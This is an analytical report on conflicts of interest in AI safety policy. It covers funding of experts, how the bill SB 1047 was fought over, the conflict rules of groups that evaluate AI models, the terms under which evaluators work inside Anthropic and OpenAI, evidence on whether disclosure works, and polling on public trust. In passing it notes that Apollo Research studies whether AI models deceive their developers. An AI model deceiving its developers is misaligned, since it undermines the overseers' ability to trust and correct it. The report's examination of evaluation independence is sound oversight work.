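- **The "kill switch".** Li wrote that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI, because developers would hesitate to build on downloaded programs that might later be deleted. Lovely and his co-author called this false. Brookings was less sure. A June amendment had limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled, but another phrase still applied it to any "covered model", and legislators fixed that only in August.
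- **Small companies.** Li warned about "budding coders and entrepreneurs", and Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill covered fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) whatever it cost. Brookings answered that the bill deliberately covered only developers with enormous resources.

Andreessen Horowitz had a small point about fine-tuning, because the bill's text at the time set no minimum cost for it. The text did set a minimum amount of computing, 3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost roughly $10 million to $30 million by the bill's own dollar figures. The firm also wrote that at least three existing models, including Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1, exceeded this threshold. But their makers had trained those models from scratch, and the lower threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered.

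These errors do not show that the firm's investments caused them. Researchers at Caltech also made the claim about proving safety, and people who dislike a bill often read it uncharitably whether or not they have a financial stake in it. *Lies and deception* accuses the firm of lying, and the firm did not respond to its authors' request for comment. The letter to Wiener reads more like an aggressive legal brief than a lie, with some good points and some bad ones.

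The claims did have consequences. Brookings thought that the one about proof probably helped to remove "reasonable assurance" from the bill, which ended up asking for "reasonable care" instead. If so, a false claim by the bill's opponents changed its text, which is more than anyone has shown for Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan. (Brookings has funders too, and its article says only that they are "diverse".)

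Anthropic probably got more from the legislature than any opponent did. It offered to support the bill if legislators narrowed the state's power to penalise developers before a model had caused serious harm. They largely agreed, and Brookings judged that this significantly weakened the bill. Anthropic's financial interest in that change was as clear as Andreessen Horowitz's interest in the bill's defeat. Lovely reported that Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. However, Anthropic made its request in an open letter under its own name, so readers could see that it came from an interested party.

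### Professors with technology company money

Concern about industry funding of academics predates the fight over AI safety. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. A more recent count shows how hard it is to decide which academics have a conflict of interest.

In February 2024, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, held a private roundtable with 22 academics. He had promised "some objectivity" in place of advice from technology executives. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, published that May, found that 15 of the 22 had ties to big technology companies and that Khanna had not disclosed those ties. His office did not respond to the group's questions.

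The watchdog used a broad definition of a tie. Eight of the 15 had worked for or with a technology company, or had received research money from one or from a technology executive's philanthropy. Another joined Google DeepMind within days of the event. The remaining six were connected mainly through organisations that had taken such money. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, for example, made the list partly because Google and others fund Creative Commons, a nonprofit whose board he chaired until 2007. If those six are not counted as having ties, the share falls to 41%, which is still high for an event Khanna had presented as an alternative to industry advice.

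Some people on the list have criticised the influence of others' money. Deborah Raji, who told Politico that licensing would entrench big AI companies, is listed because she had worked with Google's ethical AI team and held a fellowship at a nonprofit that technology companies co-founded. Li and Ng are also listed. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a group much closer to AI safety, is listed because he was an adjunct fellow at a think tank with technology company donors. He replied that the think tank did not pay him and that his centre accepts no money from for-profit companies.

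If a watchdog applied the same definition to safety money, it would count anyone who had worked for a group with an Open Philanthropy grant. The Stanford Review used much the same method when it traced the past jobs of the people behind the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. If the method was unfair to them, it was also unfair to Lessig.

Direct payments are better evidence of a conflict. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, had received $690,000 from Microsoft for research on AI decision-making. She replied that the money was an unrestricted gift with no obligations. Those terms rule out Microsoft's control over her findings, but not the hope of another gift. The computer science professors who took Sam Bankman-Fried's money as an ordinary grant were in a similar position.

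The AI Now Institute started with money from Microsoft Research, Google and DeepMind, but later stopped taking funds from big technology companies and became more critical of them. The watchdog noted the change but still counted the institute's co-director, Sarah Myers West, among the 15.

### Watchdogs and the 2026 elections

The two AI election networks faced the same disclosure rules, and both received much attention from reporters and watchdogs. Molly White's tracker covered spending on both sides, race by race. Sledge analysed both networks' records and found that they had put $50.7 million into the primaries. He also described an analysis by the consumer watchdog Public Citizen of what it calls "corporate supremacist" super PACs, which are built on the cryptocurrency industry's model.

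*Robo-Trump*, by the watchdog group Public Citizen, counts $48.6 million that technology companies and executives gave or pledged for Trump's inauguration and his White House ballroom. It lists $1 million each from Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Sam Altman, and $50,000 from Anthropic.

A September 2026 case study by Campaign Legal Center compares "Big AI" to the oil and drug industries and counts Anthropic's gifts alongside those of Andreessen and Horowitz. If its total of more than $180 million includes both of Anthropic's $20 million gifts, up to 22% of the "industry" money came from a company funding the other side of the debate over regulation. The case study describes all of the money as an open effort to elect sympathetic candidates, although Anthropic barred the use of its gifts for elections. Anthropic belongs in the study because it is an AI company with a large interest in the rules,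 but readers can't use the total to measure opposition to regulation.

The watchdogs have their own policy goals. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) notes that the heads of leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and treats this as a reason to regulate. Public Citizen therefore agrees with safety groups on an important question. The watchdogs' figures are still easier to check than most claims about influence, at least where they rely on public filings.

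Official action has been weaker than the reporting, and Campaign Legal Center's complaint had still led nowhere by late October.

### The limits of the comparison

These pairs cannot show how much scrutiny the average industry-funded expert receives, because critics had already singled out Horizon and Hendrycks, and the other cases are their nearest equivalents in industry. The sums also differ greatly, since Gray Swan was a small start-up and World Labs raised $230 million.

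The number of articles about each side is also a poor guide, because some interests need more explaining. A reporter who calls LeCun Meta's chief scientist has told readers most of what they need to know, but a Horizon fellow looks like any other congressional aide, so reporters have to investigate to learn who pays the salary. Heavier coverage of safety money between 2023 and 2025 might reflect how little the public knew about it rather than hostility from the press. Much of the closest scrutiny of industry money came only in 2026, when super PACs had to report large donations and candidates made an issue of them.

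A content analysis would give a better answer. Researchers could take a random sample of news stories that quote experts on AI regulation and record whether readers could tell from each story who pays the expert. The best comparisons would be between stories about the same bill in the same outlet. Media critics mostly offer individual examples. Common Dreams, for instance, carried a complaint that a Texas broadcaster had called executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies "industry experts" who were helping Congress. A critic with the opposite complaint could probably find stories that quote the Center for AI Safety without mentioning Moskovitz.

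## How did funders and experts respond, and do such remedies work?

Safety groups have responded to the criticism mainly with rules about personal money, which cover who may own shares, who may sit on a board and whose donations a nonprofit may accept. Rules like these would have applied to Dan Hendrycks' stake in Gray Swan. They do much less to address the field's reliance on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supplied more than half of its philanthropic money, according to an estimate from late 2024. Disclosure is the most popular remedy, but it made advice worse in its best-known experimental test.

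### Open Philanthropy changes its name

On November 18, 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) dropped the name Open Philanthropy. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it now worked for many donors, as its founders had always intended. It had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the announcement. Its programmes became funds that other donors can join. Its communications director added in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) that people often confused the organisation with better-known ones.

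Neither of them mentioned political criticism, and the change would probably have happened without it. So far, the change has done little to diversify AI safety funding. Outside donors gave more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The two large pooled funds that Berger described deal with lead poisoning and economic growth.

A pooled AI fund also splits the cost of grants among more donors, but the same staff still choose who gets the money. Coefficient Giving's other option, a list of possible grants from which donors choose, would do more to help a grantee who has fallen out with those staff.

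The old name also signalled unusual openness. In its early years the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation it had with experts, but its communications director wrote that such "radical transparency didn't scale well." Each fund now lists its own featured grants instead of using a shared central database, and names only the donors who agree to it. Coefficient Giving says in its privacy policy that it publishes many grants but makes exceptions where this could endanger someone, such as a grantee in a sensitive political environment. That exception is sensible, but overall these practices will make it harder for outsiders to add up what the funder spends on Washington, the figure its spokesman withheld from Politico in 2023.

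### Rules on shares, boards and company money

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* sets fairly strict rules for its staff. Anyone who investigates grants must keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that overlap with their work, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then decides whether to inform the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. The policy also discourages them from joining grantees' boards, as Holden Karnofsky did in 2017 when he joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant to OpenAI.

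The organisation does not publish the staff lists, so readers can't check whether a particular grant involved a conflict. The public summary covers only "team members" and does not mention the donors' investments, although Moskovitz's Anthropic shares mattered more than any programme officer's portfolio is likely to.

The nonprofits that test or measure AI have chosen quite different rules about company money.

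| Group | Money from AI companies | Remaining conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | None, but it uses large amounts of free model access | Needs the companies' cooperation |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees, never dependent on the result | Wants repeat business |
| Epoch AI | Contracts with several developers | Owns AI and chip shares |

METR has tightened its policy on donations from AI company employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and would take such donations as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding (elizabethbarnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*). METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It can afford to, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.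 But the rule has a gap, because METR still accepts money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn finances. Such an investor has more at stake in METR's findings than most Anthropic engineers do.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants clients to pay for its evaluations. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that a healthy evaluation industry needs fair pay, as older industries do. It refuses other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a company don't work on its evaluation. Financial auditing works the same way and has the same familiar weakness, which is that the client can hire someone else next year.

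Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes more about its income than most. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and Epoch promises there to disclose industry sponsorship and access to data. It had earlier broken with that standard by waiting until December 2024 to reveal that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. It later admitted that it should have told the contributing mathematicians sooner. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that they will rise in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a clever hedge, but it gives a publisher of influential forecasts a direct interest in optimism about AI. The conflict may be small because the shares are part of a diversified portfolio, but Epoch should publish the amount.

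### What embedded evaluators may publish

In autumn 2026 the companies began letting evaluators work inside their offices, which made the terms of publication more important than the fees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff would get "employee-like access", and stated the principle that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate. Dmytro Syzov (2026), summarising the terms for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported that six METR researchers would receive company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up any veto over their reports but kept the right to redact narrow categories of information, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

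A report three weeks later showed that a company without a veto can still keep a lot from readers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a much broader power than the categories in the announcement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

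The terms of METR's earlier arrangement looked worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Deeper access will usually produce better-founded conclusions that outsiders are less able to check, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

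OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced pilots for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary.

- **Apollo Research.** Six staff will spend four months at OpenAI, with limited access (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). OpenAI may ask for the redaction of confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.
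- **Transluce.** This nonprofit lab has six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it takes no fee, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and workspace and must approve each embedded staff member. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report.
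- **Goodfire.** This company studies the inner workings of AI models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but argued that they fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Apollo agrees that its access is too narrow. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo showed some independence by publicly criticizing OpenAI a few weeks into the pilot, whatever its final report contains.

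A larger problem is that the companies choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a fix in another industry in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly chose half of 473 plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central pool and had other people recheck some readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Measuring pollution is also far easier than judging whether an AI model is deceptive. Still, the experiment offers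 better evidence for a reform than anything AI evaluators have tried. Neither Anthropic's arrangement nor OpenAI's includes random assignment or a central pool.

### Political arms, labels and a little self-criticism

Other responses were more political. Safety groups set up 501(c)(4) arms and super PACs, which separated their campaigning from their research but often made the money harder to trace, as with Public First Action's unnamed donors. Some advocates investigated their critics, as The Midas Project did with the accounts behind the 2026 backlash. Identifying critics' conflicts of interest is useful to readers, but it doesn't remove any conflicts the advocates have.

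Many people also stepped back from effective altruism, or at least from the term. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired in March 2025 that she did not identify with it and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Coefficient Giving's two essays explaining its new name never use the phrase "effective altruism". An organisation may reasonably drop a label that no longer describes it, but the change makes it harder to see when two experts share a background, which legislators need to know to judge whether the experts are independent of each other. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, objected for a different reason, arguing in *Effective Altruism in the Age of AGI* (2025) that effective altruists had become too worried about their image.

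The most searching criticism from inside the AI safety community came from Richard Ngo, who was then working on AI governance at OpenAI. In *Towards More Cooperative AI Safety Strategies* (2024), he called the community "structurally power-seeking". He meant that its members tended to pursue money, elite recruits, jobs at the leading companies and influence over governments, not that they were selfish. He argued that outsiders naturally resist a group that does this, however good its reasons, and he wanted the community to work harder at being competent and at being legitimate in other people's eyes. His argument explains why the Horizon story was so persuasive even though nobody had traced a bill to a fellow. It also implies that disclosure rules alone would not have prevented the suspicion, because people were reacting to the accumulation of influence as well as to the secrecy.

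### Does disclosure work?

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some students, the estimators, guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and sent the estimators suggestions. Estimators and one group of advisers earned more when the estimators guessed accurately. The other advisers earned more when the estimators guessed too high, and only some of their estimators knew about this incentive.

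| How the adviser earned money | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led the conflicted advisers to exaggerate their suggestions by another $4.00. Estimators guessed $6.02 below the advice when they knew about the conflict, compared with $3.35 below it when they did not. That extra $2.67 discount was too small to offset the $4.00 increase, so their guesses ended up $1.33 higher. Estimators earned less money with disclosure, and advisers earned more.

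Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons. Advisers may have felt morally free to exaggerate once estimators had been warned, and they may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice. Either reason could apply to an AI expert who opens her testimony by mentioning a start-up and then argues harder for the bill.

The students, though, had no reputation to protect and could not avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn down the payment that created the conflict. When advisers would have to disclose the payment, more of them refused it to have nothing to declare, and the advice improved. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), by Bryan Church and Xi Kuang, found that disclosure reduced bias if the people receiving the advice could punish a misleading adviser. Public debate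 about AI is closer to these two experiments than to the one with the coin jars. Hendrycks gave up his Gray Swan shares about a week after the company's launch revealed that he held them, much as Sah and Loewenstein's findings would suggest.

It is harder to know how readers respond to a disclosure. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when its maker had supposedly paid for the trial as when the government had. The doctors marked down rigorous trials as much as sloppy ones. In *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019), Leslie John and colleagues randomly chose whether reviewers of 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal saw the authors' disclosures,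 and the ratings hardly differed. So some expert readers discount industry-funded research without regard to its rigor, while others barely respond to disclosures. A legislator can learn from a disclosure that bias is possible but not how large it is, so she will usually need a second opinion from someone without the same interest.

### What divestment and firewalls leave in place

Divestment can end a personal stake, but not dependence on a donor. A donor firewall, a rule that keeps funders from influencing findings, hiring or placements, deals with part of that problem. Horizon relies on one when it says that donors don't choose the offices where its fellows work. A good firewall can stop a donor from rewriting a report, but staff know that the donor can still decline to fund the next one.

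In *It Looks Like There Are Some Good Funding Opportunities in AI Safety Right Now* (December 2024), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers group 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The estimate excludes government and AI company spending. The share may have fallen since, as METR and others have found new donors. Good Ventures also changed what the field worked on, without having to edit any papers, by ending its funding for some kinds of work. Todd's examples include many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and the rationalist community.

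Some organisations are much more dependent. Epoch's page lists about $50.1 million in donations of $70,000 or more between 2022 and October 2026, and $47.8 million of it, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving. Epoch says that it insists on editorial independence, and it may well have it. But if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, most of Epoch's staff would probably have to find other jobs. Longer grants would help, as would a promise from donors to give any group they drop a final year or two of funding. A rule that no donor may supply more than, say, 40% of a budget would help more, but today it would force many groups to shrink.

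Neither remedy affects friendships or shared beliefs. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people who had lived with or dated the staff they were auditing. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but it can't divest from friendships, and such ties will persist for years in a small field with few qualified people.

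A remedy for shared beliefs would look more like Bero and Grundy's proposal to put people who disagree on the same panel. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about eight weeks of reading and argument. The worried group's median estimate that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Neither estimate changed much, which suggests that the groups didn't disagree simply because they hadn't heard each other's case. Both estimates and the reasons behind them are more useful to a legislator than either group's list of donors.

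## Did the criticism damage the experts' standing?

The criticism probably didn't damage the experts' standing much, except perhaps inside the Trump administration. Most Americans share the experts' worries about AI, and congressional offices still host Horizon's fellows. But pollsters have rarely asked whether people trust AI risk experts, and nobody seems to have measured that trust before and after a particular attack. An expert can also lose standing with one audience but not another, so the question needs separate answers for the public, legislators, the executive branch and fellow researchers.

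### How worried is the public?

In the most quoted poll, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Public First, a London polling firm that shares its name with the American super PAC network, surveyed 2,064 people online for Politico (Anadolu Agency, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results. The table also includes Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

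| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23 | Pace of AI | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow |
| Politico, from Anadolu Agency | September 13–15 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | September 24–28 | Pace of AI in the US | 64% too quick, about a quarter about right, 8% too slow |
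| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

The dates don't support Forlini's use of the 63% figure as a sign that fear of AI had grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism. Public First started its survey the day before President Trump called the danger a hoax and finished it the day after, so the survey mostly measured what people already thought. The two polls on the pace of AI are a better test because one came seven months before the attacks and the other just after them. Their results, 63% and 64%, are almost the same. The comparison is rough, since 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, but it gives no sign that the attacks either calmed people down or backfired.

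Support for particular policies depends heavily on the choices offered. In the Politico poll, 48% preferred to pause development and 31% to continue it. When Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, 47% chose it and 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Campaigners who quote the Politico figure as support for a halt are probably overstating that support.

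Republicans are the most natural audience for a Republican administration's attacks, and they worry less about AI than Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly. A year earlier, the gap was much smaller on a different question. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats considered AI very or extremely risky for society. The parties may have moved apart since then, or people may follow their party more closely on the pace of AI than on its risks. Even so, most Republicans think AI is moving too fast, and 60% of Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

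The experts' critics also have little credibility on AI. Only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling it, and 39% trusted neither party to do it well.

### Worry about AI is not trust in experts

People can fear AI without believing anyone at the Center for AI Safety, or even having heard of them. Many may simply distrust AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

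In Eom and colleagues' data, worry about AI is only loosely connected to trust in scientists. The researchers scored people on how far they trust science, want scientists involved in public decisions and expect science to benefit society. Among those with low scores, 53% thought AI very or extremely risky, compared with 48% of those with high scores.

A survey published by the Future of Life Institute is consistent with this. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults that autumn whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody, as did 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. AI researchers at universities and international bodies were the most trusted, and AI researchers at nonprofits were also among the more trusted sources. The Institute has an interest in that result, although its own staff would fall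 into the nonprofit category, which ranked below university researchers.

Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, while 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. The figure for companies looks surprisingly high compared with Quinnipiac's. People may think better of companies than of the executives who run them, or their opinion of both may have worsened since 2025.

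The best data on trust over time come from *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), in which national samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults rated scientists from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Rating | AI scientists, Feb 2024 | AI scientists, Feb 2025 | All scientists, Feb 2025 | Climate scientists, Nov 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
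| Unbiased in their area | 2.76 | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Share my values | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |

Politico's article on the Future of Life Institute, the TESCREAL paper and the dispute over Dan Hendrycks' stake in Gray Swan all came in the year between the two AI surveys, but trust in AI scientists hardly changed. Judging by the study's standard errors, any real fall was probably no more than about 0.1 points. The gap between liberals and conservatives on the overall scale also shrank, from 0.48 points to 0.28, compared with a gap of 1.32 for climate scientists.

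These results rule out a general collapse of trust in 2024, but they are weak evidence about trust in the particular experts who were attacked. The category "AI scientists" includes the companies' own researchers, and most respondents had probably never heard of Gray Swan. The surveys also ended before OpenAI's subpoenas and the administration's campaign.

No public poll seems to have asked about Horizon, the Center for AI Safety or effective altruism by name. The Politico poll came closest to testing one of the critics' theories. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the leaders were marketing their products. But the question was about company leaders, who have more to sell than nonprofit researchers do.

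### Did legislators stop listening?

Horizon has the clearest record of continued access. It has kept growing, and congressional offices of both parties have taken its fellows. Politico's article is easy to find, so these offices have presumably decided that the fellows' help is worth the association with Horizon. Horizon might still have grown faster without the article.

The criticism may have done RAND minor harm. In a December 2023 letter, House Science Committee leaders questioned NIST grants made without competition. If RAND was in line for one, the letter may have cost it that money. But the committee leaders objected to the procedure and the quality of the evidence, so RAND could have faced the same complaint with a different donor.

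Hendrycks had the most direct conflict of interest, so his later career is the most interesting test of whether the criticism did damage. In November 2024 he became an advisor to Scale AI for $12 a year and no equity, according to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. Goldman repeated the Gray Swan accusation, although Hendrycks had promised to divest in July. The accusation did not stop Scale AI, a company valued at $14 billion, from appointing him. His center was still prominent enough in November 2026 to gather about 90 signatures against Anthropic.

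These facts show that Hendrycks kept his standing with companies and other activists, but they are weaker evidence about his standing with legislators. A count of how often he and his colleagues have testified since July 2024 and how many bills they have sponsored would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

Encode, another of SB 1047's sponsors, kept working with legislators and helped with SB 53, which became law. In June 2026, Axios asked Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, to comment on the New York primary. Calvin said that Alex Bores had been polling in single digits before the industry's super PAC attacked him. Calvin was an interested party whose side lost the race, but Bores did finish much closer than that polling would suggest.

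Some legislators also still want the policies that the experts recommend. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that when the poll came out, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and a "comprehensive testing regime". The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, whose AI transparency bill the White House had opposed, told Axios that he would keep working on AI in the state senate. These positions don't prove that either man trusts any particular safety group, but politicians would be unlikely to take up AI risk if they thought donors had invented the issue.

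### The executive branch

The experts have most clearly lost favour in the executive branch, whose officials attacked effective altruism in September 2026. Forlini describes the campaign as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation, and reports a worry that it could break up the emerging agreement between the parties.

This hostility was not obvious when Trump won in 2024. Hendrycks was a well-known safety advocate whose recent conflict of interest had been widely reported, but Goldman suggested then that hiring him might help Scale AI strengthen its ties to the incoming administration, because he was close to Musk.

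It is much easier to document insults to outside experts than decisions to exclude them. There seems to be no public case of an agency dismissing an outside expert, or refusing to consult one, because of a grant from Moskovitz or a link to effective altruism. Horizon says its alumni work at the State Department and the Department of War. The government's AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, and RAND still gets most of its money from the federal government.

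But most of that evidence dates from before September 2026, and an official can exclude someone by not calling, which leaves no record. Horizon's next few classes should be better evidence. If executive branch placements fall while congressional ones hold steady, the attacks probably did some harm. If both fall, the cause is more likely to be a hiring freeze or a general loss of interest in AI fellows.

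### Fellow researchers

Surveys of AI researchers mainly cover the risks and seldom cover opinions of the people who warn of them. Most respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey wanted safety research to get more priority, which suggests that the field doesn't see such research as something that matters only to its donors. But a researcher can support the work and still think that the best-known groups do it badly.

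Academics have also continued to work on AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, almost all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Among those with a recorded employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% at the companies building the most advanced models. Nearly half of the 272 reported expertise in AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, the risk critics most often dismiss as science fiction. Because the study selected people who already worked on AI risk, it can't show how colleagues outside the field regard them.

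*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) surveyed a broader group of 111 AI experts, including academics and engineers in industry. The survey was designed to find out which arguments and objections persuaded them and how well they knew the theory behind AI safety. It had no question about whether they trusted the people making the arguments, which would have helped show whether the criticism had damaged those people's standing.

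The open disputes suggest that researchers object to the risk experts' funding less often than to their evidence. Timnit Gebru and Shazeda Ahmed have criticised the field's funding, but they and others also complain that its members review one another's work and publish outside journals. The complaint about reviewing and publishing is probably more damaging among scientists. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, distinguishes a scientist's credibility with the public from her credibility with her peers, who judge whether she can still produce objective knowledge. Repeatable tests can settle doubts about that, but they are mostly unavailable for forecasts of extinction.

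### Experiments on advocacy and funding

Experiments in other fields give some idea of how much credibility an expert can expect to lose. In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults the biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The post ranged from a neutral statement about carbon dioxide to a call for a specific policy. The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* gives the sample size as 1,235.

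Wilson's credibility held up when he called for action on climate change, and even for limits on emissions from coal plants. It fell only when he recommended building more nuclear plants, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article by one of the researchers. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes that fall as slight. People seem to have reacted more to the policy than to a scientist promoting one.

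With six versions of the post, each group had only about 206 people. The margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about a fifth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of individual ratings), so the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of credibility. It also tested a single post, not years of lobbying. But on this evidence, an AI expert risks little by recommending safety testing, which large majorities support, though one who recommends a permanent ban might lose more.

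Industry funding seems to damage experts' standing more than advocacy does. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments on imaginary research projects. In the first, 526 people read about a study of trans fats by some combination of Kellogg's, Purdue University, a federal health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit. Across the experiments, people considered a project less fair when a company took part, and therefore a less legitimate source of knowledge. Besley and colleagues cite earlier research that found people trust nonprofit scientists less than university scientists but more than industry scientists.

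This may explain why critics work so hard to connect safety groups to Anthropic. A foundation grant puts an expert in the middle category, but the expert drops to the lowest if critics persuade people that Moskovitz's money is really Anthropic's.

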